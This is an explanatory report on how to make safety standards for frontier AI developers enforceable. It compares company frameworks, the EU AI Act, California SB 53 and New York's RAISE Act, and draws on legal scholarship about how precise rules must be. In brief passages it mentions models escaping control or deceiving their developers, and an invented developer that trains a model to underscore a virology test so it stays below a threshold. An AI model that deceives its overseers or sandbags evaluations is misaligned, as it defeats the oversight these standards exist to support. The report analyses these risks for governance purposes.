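# Making safety standards for AI developers enforceable, and how clear their requirements must be

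## What these standards are and what enforcing one takes

A safety standard for AI developers is a document, voluntary or legal, that sets out what a company must do to limit serious harm from its AI models. The harms are help with biological or chemical weapons, automated attacks on computer networks, and models that escape the control of the people running them. The standards cover frontier developers, the small group of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The first company policies of this kind date from 2023. By late 2026 there was also an international pledge, a European statute with a detailed code under it, three American state laws, and an agreement between the White House and six companies.

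Each of these documents contains requirements, which are single obligations such as publishing certain information, running a particular test, or reporting an accident within a set number of days. Some requirements are precise, while others leave nearly everything to judgement. People who draft, sign, audit or litigate these documents therefore need to know how clear a requirement must be before anyone can hold a developer to it, and how much they can still enforce when the wording is loose.

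### The main instruments

The oldest of these standards is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities it tests for and which safeguards follow. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. In most of these frameworks, the developer promises to take certain measures, called safeguards, if a trigger is met. The trigger is usually a threshold of capability. OpenAI's framework, in the version METR excerpted, has a trigger called "High" for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it when it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI then holds back release until its safeguards "sufficiently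 minimize" the risk of severe harm.

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. xAI and Magic rely on numerical test scores, while Microsoft uses qualitative levels, which it defends as more flexible when risk assessment methods are still immature.

Frameworks spread through voluntary commitments before any law required them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing among other things to publish a framework, and four more joined later. METR's list includes twelve companies, so at least eight of the twenty signatories still had nothing METR counted as a framework nineteen months after the summit.

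According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the EU AI Act covers every company that offers a model in the EU trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver. Regulators can also designate models below that threshold case by case, according to the think tank Third Way. The Act uses training compute as a proxy for dangerous capability, which nobody can measure directly. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply with the Act.

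California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that this design lets companies choose their own risk practices and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. They say it inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

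When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) in December 2025, she objected in writing that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum and traces the amendments that followed, which brought the law close to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, one amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a "large frontier developer" with a revenue-based one. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026, and KPMG (2026) describes it as based on the New York and California laws.

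At the federal level, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026.

| Instrument | Who wrote it | Whom it binds | How specific it is | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks (since September 2023) | Each developer, for itself | The developer that publishes it | Varies: most have capability thresholds, a few rely on test scores; safeguards often stay general | The company's own management and board; in California also the Attorney General, against large developers |
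| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul (May 2024) | Companies and the host governments | Sixteen companies at first, twenty later, by promise only | Clear on publishing a framework; each company sets its own thresholds | Nobody |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | EU legislators; independent experts drafted the Code | The Act: developers of models at or above 10²⁵ operations, and others by designation. The Code: its signatories | The Act is mostly general; the Code adds detail, such as incident deadlines of 2 to 15 days | European Commission, with a start date of August 2026 |
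| California SB 53 (September 2025) | California Legislature | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Fixed thresholds and deadlines; the developer chooses what its framework promises | Attorney General alone, for civil penalties |
| New York RAISE Act (final text March 2026, in effect 1 January 2027) | New York legislature, after talks with the governor | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Like SB 53, with a more detailed framework and a 72-hour incident deadline | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |
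| Illinois SB 315 (mid-2026) | Illinois legislature | Developers of large frontier models | Close to the California and New York model | State of Illinois |
| White House accord (September 2026) | White House and six companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, by promise only | General throughout | Nobody |

In December 2026 several entries in the table were still provisional. RAISE was weeks from taking effect. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, the new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules under the law, so some of the law's detail may come later. In California, Governor Newsom had given state agencies an order in September to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification by 16 November. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a forum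 post from 17 November, notes that California law still set no level of safety that a model must reach before release.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. KPMG warns that federal policy could displace some state laws.

### Specific rules, general duties and legible requirements

Lawyers have long distinguished two ways of writing an obligation. With a specific rule, the drafter settles the content before anyone acts. For example, California requires a critical safety incident to be reported within fifteen days of discovery. With a general duty, a court, regulator or auditor settles the content case by case, usually afterwards. The classic example is the duty to take "reasonable care" in accident law. The accord's central phrase, that each company will have "robust internal controls", is also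 a general duty (reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

A single sentence can contain both a precise requirement and a vague one. SB 53 tells large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to update them "as appropriate". It is easy to check whether a review happened on time, but people can dispute whether an update was appropriate. A precise deadline can also depend on a vague trigger. California's fifteen-day period starts only when a developer discovers a "critical safety incident", and one of the four kinds of incident is a model that deceives its developer in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Two honest engineers could look at the same logs and disagree on whether the period had started.

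In this report, a requirement is legible when it is clear enough that the developer, its rivals and an outside judge would mostly agree on whether the developer had met it. Specific rules tend to be legible, with exceptions like the one above. General duties tend not to be at first, but they can become legible as rulings and industry practice accumulate. California's legislators wanted legibility at least in the definitions of who falls under the state's law. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update those definitions, and it must aim for ones that parties other than the developer can verify.

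A legible requirement is not necessarily a strict one. SB 53 requires a developer to publish the release date of each new frontier model and the languages it supports. It is easy to tell whether a company has done so, but the information does very little for public safety. California's fifteen-day deadline for incident reports and New York's 72-hour deadline are equally legible, but New York's is much stricter. OpenAI's promise to hold back a model until it has sufficiently minimized the risk could turn out to be very demanding or hardly demanding at all, and its wording alone does not settle which.

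Legislators have sometimes stated a general duty without imposing one. In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislature declared that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care". The amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, has nearly the same sentence. SB 53's operative sections contain no such duty and instead cover documents, reports, truthful statements and the company's own framework.

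### Five steps

A requirement is enforceable when others can observe what the developer did, an authorized body can determine whether those actions breached the requirement, and a breach brings a consequence that matters to the developer.

The Seoul commitments had the early steps of enforcement but lacked the later ones. A promise to publish a framework is very clear, and anyone could check online whether a company had kept it. METR's list came close to a finding, but neither METR nor anyone else had authority over the signatories, and companies that published nothing faced no penalty under the pledge.

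An invented case shows how the steps depend on each other. A company called Arden publishes a framework. If a new model scores above 60 percent on a named virology test, the framework requires Arden to give an outside team twenty working days to attack the model's safeguards before release. (According to Kodama and Chen, the EU's Code recommends twenty days for evaluators.) The model scores 71 percent. A rival is about to launch, so Arden gives the team eight days and releases the model.

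When every step is in place, enforcement is quick. The testers' contract shows eight days, the state's attorney general obtains the contract, and a court compares the eight days with the required twenty. The fine is large enough that Arden's board would have preferred to wait.

If the framework had promised only "appropriate outside testing", the attorney general could not use the same contract to show a violation, whatever her powers or the size of the fine, because eight days may well be appropriate.

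Suppose the requirement again specifies twenty days, but the testers have signed a confidentiality agreement and no regulator can see the contract. Arden has then broken a clear requirement without anyone outside knowing.

Then the number leaks. Arden answers that the launch was a limited preview, which it does not count as a release, and that the other twelve days came before the model was generally available. Someone has to check the dates and decide what "release" meant. Until then, Arden's customers will believe either the accusation or the denial, depending on which they prefer.

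A newspaper and two of the developer's rivals might competently investigate whether it breached a standard, but their conclusion binds nobody. If only the attorney general can sue, as with civil penalties under California's law, and her office has other priorities, no court will decide whether there was a breach.

Finally, suppose she sues and wins. The court imposes a $1 million penalty, the actual maximum per violation under SB 53, whose heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue. If launching early earned Arden $40 million in those twelve days, it has good reason to do the same next time.

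Steps that are merely weak do similar damage, because their success rates multiply. If outsiders noticed half of all breaches and could prove half of those, and the authorities pursued half of the proven breaches, only one breach in eight would have any consequence.

### Voluntary promises and legal force

It is tempting to sort the table into laws, which someone can enforce, and promises, which nobody can. The sorting fails in both directions.

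Company frameworks began as promises. Since SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework risks a civil penalty, and Kodama and Chen tell laboratory staff that the commitments in it are legally binding. A framework written before the law can therefore gain legal force without any change to its text. The state supplied the enforcing body and the penalty, and left the company to write the requirements. The EU's Code is also more than a promise, although signing is optional and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must still show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that such a company may face more requests for information.

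Conversely, a legal obligation can exist for some time before it can be enforced. Signatories of the Code were supposed to comply from August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement was not due to begin until August 2026, so the Commission could not impose penalties during that year.

The accord is voluntary, and nobody can currently enforce the accord itself. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor and no single testing method, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president himself described the approach as "self-policing". The accord's text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If a legislature enacted the steps word for word, it would create a body to enforce them and a consequence for breaking them, but the judge in the first case would still have to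 decide what "robust" means.

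## How specific a requirement should be

Someone has to decide which controls a standard requires, and its drafters choose who does this and when. They can list the controls in the standard itself, or they can require "robust internal controls" and leave a judge to decide later what that means.

### Paying before or after

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of specific rules and general duties, which American lawyers usually call "standards". To write a specific rule, a regulator has to study the hazard and choose the right precaution before anyone acts. With a general duty, the regulator skips most of that work, but every developer has to work out what the duty requires, and a court may later repeat the analysis. Specific rules therefore tend to cost more to write but less to apply.

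A specific rule can cost more to write than a general duty but less overall if it is applied to enough releases. Suppose a regulator wants developers to test their models before release. In this invented example, a specific rule costs $3 million to write and $100,000 to apply to each release, while a general duty costs $500,000 to write and $300,000 to apply. The rule costs $2.5 million more at the start but saves $200,000 on each release, so it becomes cheaper overall at the 13th release.

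If the whole industry releases twenty models a year, it reaches that point in seven and a half months. A rule that stays valid for two years covers forty releases and costs 7.0 in total, against 12.5 for the duty. But if a new training method makes the rule obsolete after six months, the rule has covered only ten releases and cost 4.0, against 3.5 for the duty. A regulator that wrote a new rule every six months would spend 16.0 over two years, which is also more than the duty's 12.5.

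This calculation favours general duties more in frontier AI than in most fields. A tax authority applies the same provisions to millions of returns, whereas only a few companies train frontier models, and they change their methods often. But some requirements go out of date faster than others. A rule that names a particular biology test may be useless within a year, once every new model gets nearly full marks. A deadline for reporting accidents could last for decades, because it doesn't depend on how companies train their models.

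Kaplow also argued that people can more easily find out what a published rule requires, so their conduct is more likely to reflect it than to reflect a duty whose content is decided only after they act. He treated the amount of detail as a separate question, since a specific rule can be crude or intricate, and a court applying a general duty can consider few facts or many. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997), an encyclopedia entry, covers precision and timing in separate parts. A drafter who finds a rule too crude can therefore write a more detailed one, though this takes more effort, and does not have to leave the question to a court.

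### Three tests for the wording

A low-cost rule is no help if it requires the wrong thing. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, Diver (1983) said drafters should want rules to be transparent (the words have a meaning that everyone concerned accepts), accessible (people can apply the rule to a real situation without much trouble) and congruent (following the rule produces the behaviour the drafter wanted).

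Diver's example is the retirement of airline pilots. The regulator wants a pilot to stop flying when the expected harm from accidents exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. Diver compares three ways to write this requirement. The first, which was the American rule at the time, bars anyone past their sixtieth birthday. The second bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third refers to tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other measurements.

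The age limit of sixty is unambiguous, but it grounds many pilots who could fly safely and may leave some dangerous younger ones in the air. The "unreasonable risk" standard seems much closer to the regulator's aim, but people will interpret it in widely different ways. The tables are objective and might sort pilots accurately, but they may be too hard to use.

A drafter deciding which AI models need outside testing before release has much the same options. She can require testing for models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, for models that pose an unreasonable risk, or for models whose scores on a long series of biology, hacking and deception tests fall within certain ranges.

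Diver doubted that any wording would be free of drawbacks. If the regulator exempts healthy sixty-year-olds from the age limit, it has to define "healthy". "Reasonably healthy" is vague, while a requirement to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. Adding factors such as age, alertness and skill to the vague wording helps very little unless the drafter also says how much each one counts. Company safety frameworks that promise to "consider" a list of factors before release have the same weakness.

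Diver also suggested measuring the three qualities by giving a series of hypothetical cases to a sample of the people bound by a rule. The respondents' agreement with one another would measure the rule's transparency, their agreement with the answers the drafter intended would measure its congruence, and the time they needed would measure its accessibility. Diver thought such measurements would be costly and imperfect, but the transparency measurement comes close to a direct test of whether a requirement is legible. Engineers at two rival developers and lawyers in an attorney general's office could each judge the same thirty imaginary releases, and a drafter could see where their answers diverged before the requirement became law.

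The experiment would also guard against judging a requirement by its wording alone. Diver points out that if everyone in aviation understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the two wordings would be equally transparent.

Diver expected clear rules where people can easily hide violations, as with the transport of hazardous chemicals, and in agencies with crowded dockets, where disputes have to be cheap to settle. He expected flexible or intricate rules where a wrong classification does great damage. Large groups of negotiators tend to choose vague language because it requires them to agree on less. He also observed that policymakers write looser criteria for granting licences than for prohibiting conduct, because licensing depends on predicting complex future events.

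Frontier AI has most of these features at once. A developer can cut a test short without outsiders noticing, which is a reason for specific rules. Blocking a useful model or clearing a dangerous one could be very harmful, which is a reason for flexibility. The decision to release a model also resembles a licensing decision. Six companies and the White House had to agree on the text of the September accord, which may partly explain why it is so general.

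How specific a requirement should be differs from one requirement to the next, even within a single safety standard. Diver called generalizations about the best level of precision "inherently suspect". He was more cautious than the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal advisory body that generally favoured precision. He had written a report for ACUS that became part of his article.

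### What a developer does when the wording is vague

Diver reports that many regulators consider imprecise penalty rules a better deterrent than precise ones when the actual penalties are modest. One might hope that vague requirements would have a similar effect, with companies taking extra care because they are unsure exactly what counts as a violation.

Calfee and Craswell (1985) modelled how a profit-maximizing company responds to an uncertain legal standard, and found that the uncertainty can make it take too much care or too little. They published this in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, and returned to the question the following year in a journal article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

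A hypothetical example shows both results. A developer can spend 0, 10, 20 or 30 on safeguards and faces a penalty of 100 if a court finds it in breach. A clear rule requires it to spend at least 20. Under a vague duty, nobody knows beforehand how much is enough, and the developer's lawyers estimate the chances of being found in breach at 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the four levels of spending. The table shows the cost of the safeguards plus the expected penalty, first if the authorities pursue every breach and then if they pursue one in four.

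| Spending on safeguards | Clear rule, every breach pursued | Vague duty, every breach pursued | Clear rule, one in four pursued | Vague duty, one in four pursued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 25 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 110 | 70 | 35 | 25 |
| 20 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 27.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 32.5 |

The developer picks the lowest number in the column that applies. When the authorities pursue every breach, it spends 20 under the clear rule and 30 under the vague duty. Under the vague duty, the last 10 it spends on safeguards lowers its expected penalty from 30 to 10, which saves more than it costs. When they pursue one breach in four, the developer still spends 20 under the clear rule but spends nothing under the vague duty.

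With these numbers, the clear rule works as long as the authorities pursue more than one breach in five, while the vague duty has no effect until they pursue more than a third. If they pursue between a third and a half, the developer spends 20 under the vague duty, the same as under the clear rule, and above a half it spends 30. An understaffed regulator therefore benefits much more from clear wording than a well-staffed one. But even the clear rule fails if only one breach in eight has any consequence, as in the earlier illustration, because the developer would rather risk an expected penalty of 12.5 than spend 20.

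Calfee and Craswell derive the general condition. They write x for the amount of risk a company takes, L(x) for the harm that others can expect from it, and F(x) for the chance that a court holds the company liable. At x\*, the benefits of the activity exceed the harm by as much as possible. If a liable company pays for all the harm, its private gain from taking slightly more risk than x\* is

[1 − F(x\*)] · L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) · L(x\*)

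where the prime mark stands for how fast a quantity rises as x rises. The first term is the added harm, discounted by the chance that a court would make the company pay. It is always positive and encourages carelessness. The second term is the increased chance of having to pay for everything, including harm that a careful company would have caused as well. It encourages caution. The company takes too much risk if the first term is larger and too little if the second is.

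With a fixed penalty K, as in the invented case, the expression becomes L′(x\*) − K · F′(x\*). The deciding factor is then how much a little more care reduces the chance of being found in breach, so a regulator cannot always make up for rare enforcement by raising the penalty in proportion. If the authorities in the example pursued one breach in four and raised the penalty to 400, the developer would again spend 30, as in the third column of the table.

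Later work tends to favour clear requirements. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that companies tend to take more compliant positions when the law is less uncertain. It also argues that the market for legal advice tends to erode compliance over time, which a regulator can counter by clarifying the law or by repeating that it remains ambiguous. According to Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, large and well-advised corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague requirements and will even accept less favourable rules if they are clear. If AI developers are like these corporations, drafters can offer them clarity in exchange for stricter terms.

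### Training compute as a proxy

California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is about as specific as a trigger can be, and developers have the records needed to check it. Its weakness is congruence, or how well it picks out the models it is meant to cover. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines the same threshold in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It finds nothing in the machine learning literature to suggest that models above the threshold are especially likely to be catastrophic. Supporters of the bill mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

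In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It clearly outperformed other frontier models in mathematics and programming. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models at these tasks, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold. These models do better with more computing power while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out. Google, DeepSeek and nearly all other frontier companies soon adopted the approach.

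How to count training operations is also open to dispute. The drafter has to decide whether to include the operations one model uses to generate training data for another, and whether to count operations twice when engineers repeat them after a crash. If a model keeps learning after release, its training has no obvious end. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers can answer such questions, but states may answer them differently, and companies have a reason to argue for whichever answer keeps a model under the threshold.

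The threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models will cross it, and a regulator with few technical staff will have to spread its attention over all of them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law triggered by a model's dangerous capabilities would reward developers for not testing, because a company that never checks for a capability won't learn anything that would bring it under the law. Researchers also disagree about how to measure such capabilities, particularly while a model is still in training. The compute threshold has an advantage here, because a developer crosses it whether or not it has tested anything. A law can use compute to decide who has to test and then base the choice of safeguards on the results.

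Ball and Ramakrishnan would set the trigger for regulation at the level of the company. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count only five to ten frontier companies in the United States, which legislators can track more easily than changing training methods. Financial regulation similarly places heavier obligations on larger institutions. Regulating the whole company also covers dangers that have little to do with any single model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee.

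Spending is also a proxy, so a small team that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model would escape the rule. The sample text counts only research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of broad, human-like ability, so a company near the spending threshold could dispute which budgets count. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the wording as an illustration, and they mention combining different kinds of trigger.

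California and New York already pair a compute threshold with a revenue test. A revenue test would miss a well-funded laboratory that trains a frontier model but sells nothing, while a spending test would cover it.

### Starting with principles

The right level of detail may also change over time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin mainly with high-level principles, such as that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, and move towards specific rules later, though some requirements could be rules from the start. In the meantime, regulators and third parties would closely monitor developers' compliance, and governments would urgently build up their own expertise.

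Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind this advice. The risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and many safety practices are still at an early stage. Developers are in the best position to improve those practices, but their incentives diverge from the public interest. Regulators lack expertise and information, yet they are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. The last assumption is that developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires. They write that someone who disputes these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

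Given the assumptions about incentives and information, the plan needs close oversight from the first day. In the invented case above, the developer facing a vague duty and a one-in-four chance of being pursued spent nothing. If a government enacted the principles first and hired the inspectors a few years later, developers could respond the same way.

Someone also has to decide when to turn a principle into a rule, and Diver's experiment could help. When engineers at competing companies begin to give the same answers about what adequate testing involves, the industry has already done much of the expensive research needed to write a rule. The rule is also likely to stay valid longer, because practice is changing more slowly.

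### The case against legible requirements

Specific rules let companies satisfy the wording while ignoring the purpose. Schuett and colleagues warn of a "box-ticking attitude". Arden, the invented company discussed earlier, promised outside testing for any model scoring above 60 percent on a virology test. It could train a model to get a few questions wrong and score 59 percent. Arden would then have kept its promise without making the model any less capable in virology.

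A judge applying a general duty might see through this. A drafter could also extend the rule to require Arden to bring out the model's full ability during the test, but the rule would then have to define "full ability". Vague wording also causes mistakes, because companies and officials misread it. In Diver's analysis, a more precise text replaces errors in applying a requirement with errors in writing it. Legislators can correct a badly written rule, but amending it takes work, and the rule does damage until the amendment passes.

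A more troubling objection concerns dangers that nobody knows how to test for. In the forum post *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to release a model while they can see that a legible problem remains unsolved, but they may well release it if the problem is obscure. Dai concludes that work on legible problems can do harm, because solving them removes reasons to delay a release while the obscure problems remain. He considers making an obscure problem understandable almost as good as solving it.

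Dai's argument is about what researchers should work on, but it also applies to safety standards. If drafters accept only requirements that an outsider can check, they will cover hazards that have established tests, such as help with known pathogens. They may leave out the risk that a model subtly distorts the safety research it assists with, because no comparable test exists. A developer could then pass every check and take this as proof that its model is safe.

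Commenters under the post questioned whether leaders hold back when they see a problem. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. If companies and governments continue despite obvious problems, there is a strong case for requirements that address those problems and carry penalties. Another possibility raised in the discussion was that legible problems are generally more important. Another commenter thought that working on a half-understood problem often makes it easier to understand. A crude test in a safety standard might have that effect by giving researchers something to criticize and improve.

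General duties do not solve this problem either, because a vague duty makes a developer more careful only if extra care lowers its chance of being found in breach. Suppose nobody can tell good safeguards against a particular hazard from useless ones. The chance of being found in breach is then the same however much the developer spends on them, say 0.2. If the penalty is 100 and every breach is pursued, the expected penalty is always 20, so the developer minimizes its total expected cost by spending nothing. In Calfee and Craswell's terms, F′, the rate at which the chance of liability changes with care, is zero.

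When drafters cannot measure a hazard, they can still write clear requirements for what the developer does about it. They could require Arden to give outside researchers twenty working days with each new model and no fixed list of things to look for. They could also require it to publish a list of the hazards for which it has no adequate test. Anyone can check whether Arden granted the twenty days and published its list of those hazards, but only someone with access to the company's internal research could tell whether the list was complete.

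## Writing a requirement so that a breach can be seen

Anyone checking whether Arden has kept its promise to give outside researchers twenty working days with each new model would have to know which models the promise covers, when the twenty days begin, who at Arden must arrange the access, what records the company keeps, and whether it can withhold access in an emergency.

A checkable requirement settles such questions in advance by specifying a trigger, a test with a passing score, a safeguard, a deadline, a responsible person, the evidence the developer must keep, and any exceptions. Company frameworks contain good and bad examples of all seven.

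### What goes wrong when an element is missing

If a requirement does not make clear when it applies, a developer can maintain that it never did. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law. The framework covers models released to outsiders and "in some cases" models used only inside the company. Suppose a regulator learns that OpenAI's staff used a new model for three months before anyone assessed its risks. The regulator could not tell from the phrase "in some cases" alone whether OpenAI should have assessed the model sooner.

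*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives many more examples from a line-by-line reading of twelve companies' frameworks, though several companies have since revised the versions studied. Meta's requirement, for instance, applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so another company could relieve Meta of the requirement by releasing an equally dangerous model first.

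If a requirement doesn't specify a test and a passing score, two laboratories can examine the same model, reach opposite results and both claim to have complied. Phrases such as "meaningful uplift" allow this. OpenAI's threshold for models that speed up AI research is closer to usable. A model meets it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

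A requirement must also describe the safeguard precisely enough for an inspector to check it. Amazon named the encryption standards that protect its models, so an inspector could quickly check whether it uses them. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", which leaves the inspector to decide what is appropriate. Google DeepMind listed measures that it "may include" once a model becomes dangerous enough, so leaving one out wouldn't be a breach.

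If a requirement has no deadline, a developer can claim indefinitely that it is still working towards compliance. Anthropic promised to develop plans for auditing its security but set no date, so it could not be shown to have missed one. Microsoft undertook to re-evaluate its models at least every six months, so an outsider can ask for the results once six months have passed. In February 2025 xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. The August version of that commitment said "we may notify", which removed both the deadline and the obligation.

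When nobody in particular is responsible, each team can assume another is handling the matter, and an investigator won't know whom to question. Google DeepMind's framework once named three internal councils, but the next version referred to an "appropriate governance function".

Records matter most after a year or two, when people have left and memories differ. If developers don't have to keep test results, one that skipped a test looks the same as one that ran it properly. OpenAI and Anthropic both had staff compile written reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards for the people deciding whether to release it, and a court could later ask for those reports.

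A safety standard causes trouble if it has no exceptions or if its exceptions are too wide. If it has none, a company under pressure will invent one and defend it afterwards. Anthropic's framework had a wide exception that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor built a dangerous model without equivalent ones. The exception came with conditions, such as publicly acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to act. An outsider could check whether Anthropic had made that acknowledgement, but could hardly check whether the competitor's safeguards were worse.

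### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks on 65 criteria, taken from a risk management model that adapts practices in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. Each score could range from 0 percent, for not mentioning the matter, to 100 percent. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: finding risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the decisions. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

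Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI at 33. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. A framework combining the best passage any company had written on each criterion would have scored 51 percent, so most companies could have improved a great deal by copying their competitors.

| What a framework could contain | How the twelve scored |
|---|---|
| A process for finding previously unknown kinds of risk | Eight at zero, four at 10 percent |
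| Numerical capability thresholds | Eight at 10 percent or less |
| A numerical passing score for safeguards against misuse | None above 10 percent |
| The probability of severe harm the company would accept | None above 10 percent |
| Measures against loss of control over a model | Median of 6 percent |
| A senior executive in charge of risk | Nine at zero |
| Internal audit of risk management | Seven at zero |
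| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports | All twelve at zero |

Stelling and colleagues also scored how firmly each company promised to halt development if its safeguards fell short, and gave none more than 50 percent. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

Stelling and colleagues say that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide, to judge whether its planned response is adequate, and to tell whether it has kept its word. They think the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own learning than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account. They also acknowledge the argument for flexibility, which is that nobody yet knows which safety practices work and that rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk.

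The scores rate documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety report, while a company with excellent practices and a short framework would score badly. A company can also score well with a poor requirement, because it earns credit for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything.

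Small differences between companies' scores mean little. G42, an AI company whose framework SaferAI helped to write, has 38 percent for governance in the results table but 42 percent in the discussion. Meta and Google DeepMind scored 21 and 20 percent, while a different scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5 and 20 percent because it counted more than the text of their frameworks. Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026.

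### Turning eight pledges into thirty questions

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined the following year. The commitments did not specify how much a company had to do, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to add criteria afterwards in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and wrote a rule for judging each one. For example, the companies had committed to empowering their "trust and safety teams". A company passed if its documents identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

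Two researchers separately scored all sixteen companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent. If they had scored by coin toss, they would have agreed on about half. The exercise was close to the experiment Diver proposed for measuring how clear a rule is, and the result was mediocre even though the scorers worked together and refined their criteria as they went. Wang and colleagues name the commitments' ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements, and the whole team then settled them by discussion.

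OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13. The average was 53 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. The average there was 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9 percent, but the companies' individual results fit only the lower figure.)

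The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognize them. Companies that made no models for generating audio or images passed automatically. Among the eight that did, the average was 84 percent. A condition limiting the commitment to companies that make such models would have removed the automatic passes.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes technical guidance on meeting voluntary commitments. But its members were also among the largest developers, with more staff to write public documents, and all six had signed in the first round. One indicator was whether a company belonged to a forum that shares information about risks, which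 practically rewarded membership, but this could account for only about three points of the 33-point gap.

All these figures measure public disclosure. A zero means the researchers did not find enough published evidence, so a company that scored zero could still have guarded its model weights very well. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, although at least one company had published enough to pass each of the indicators on weights. Companies could also earn credit too easily. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

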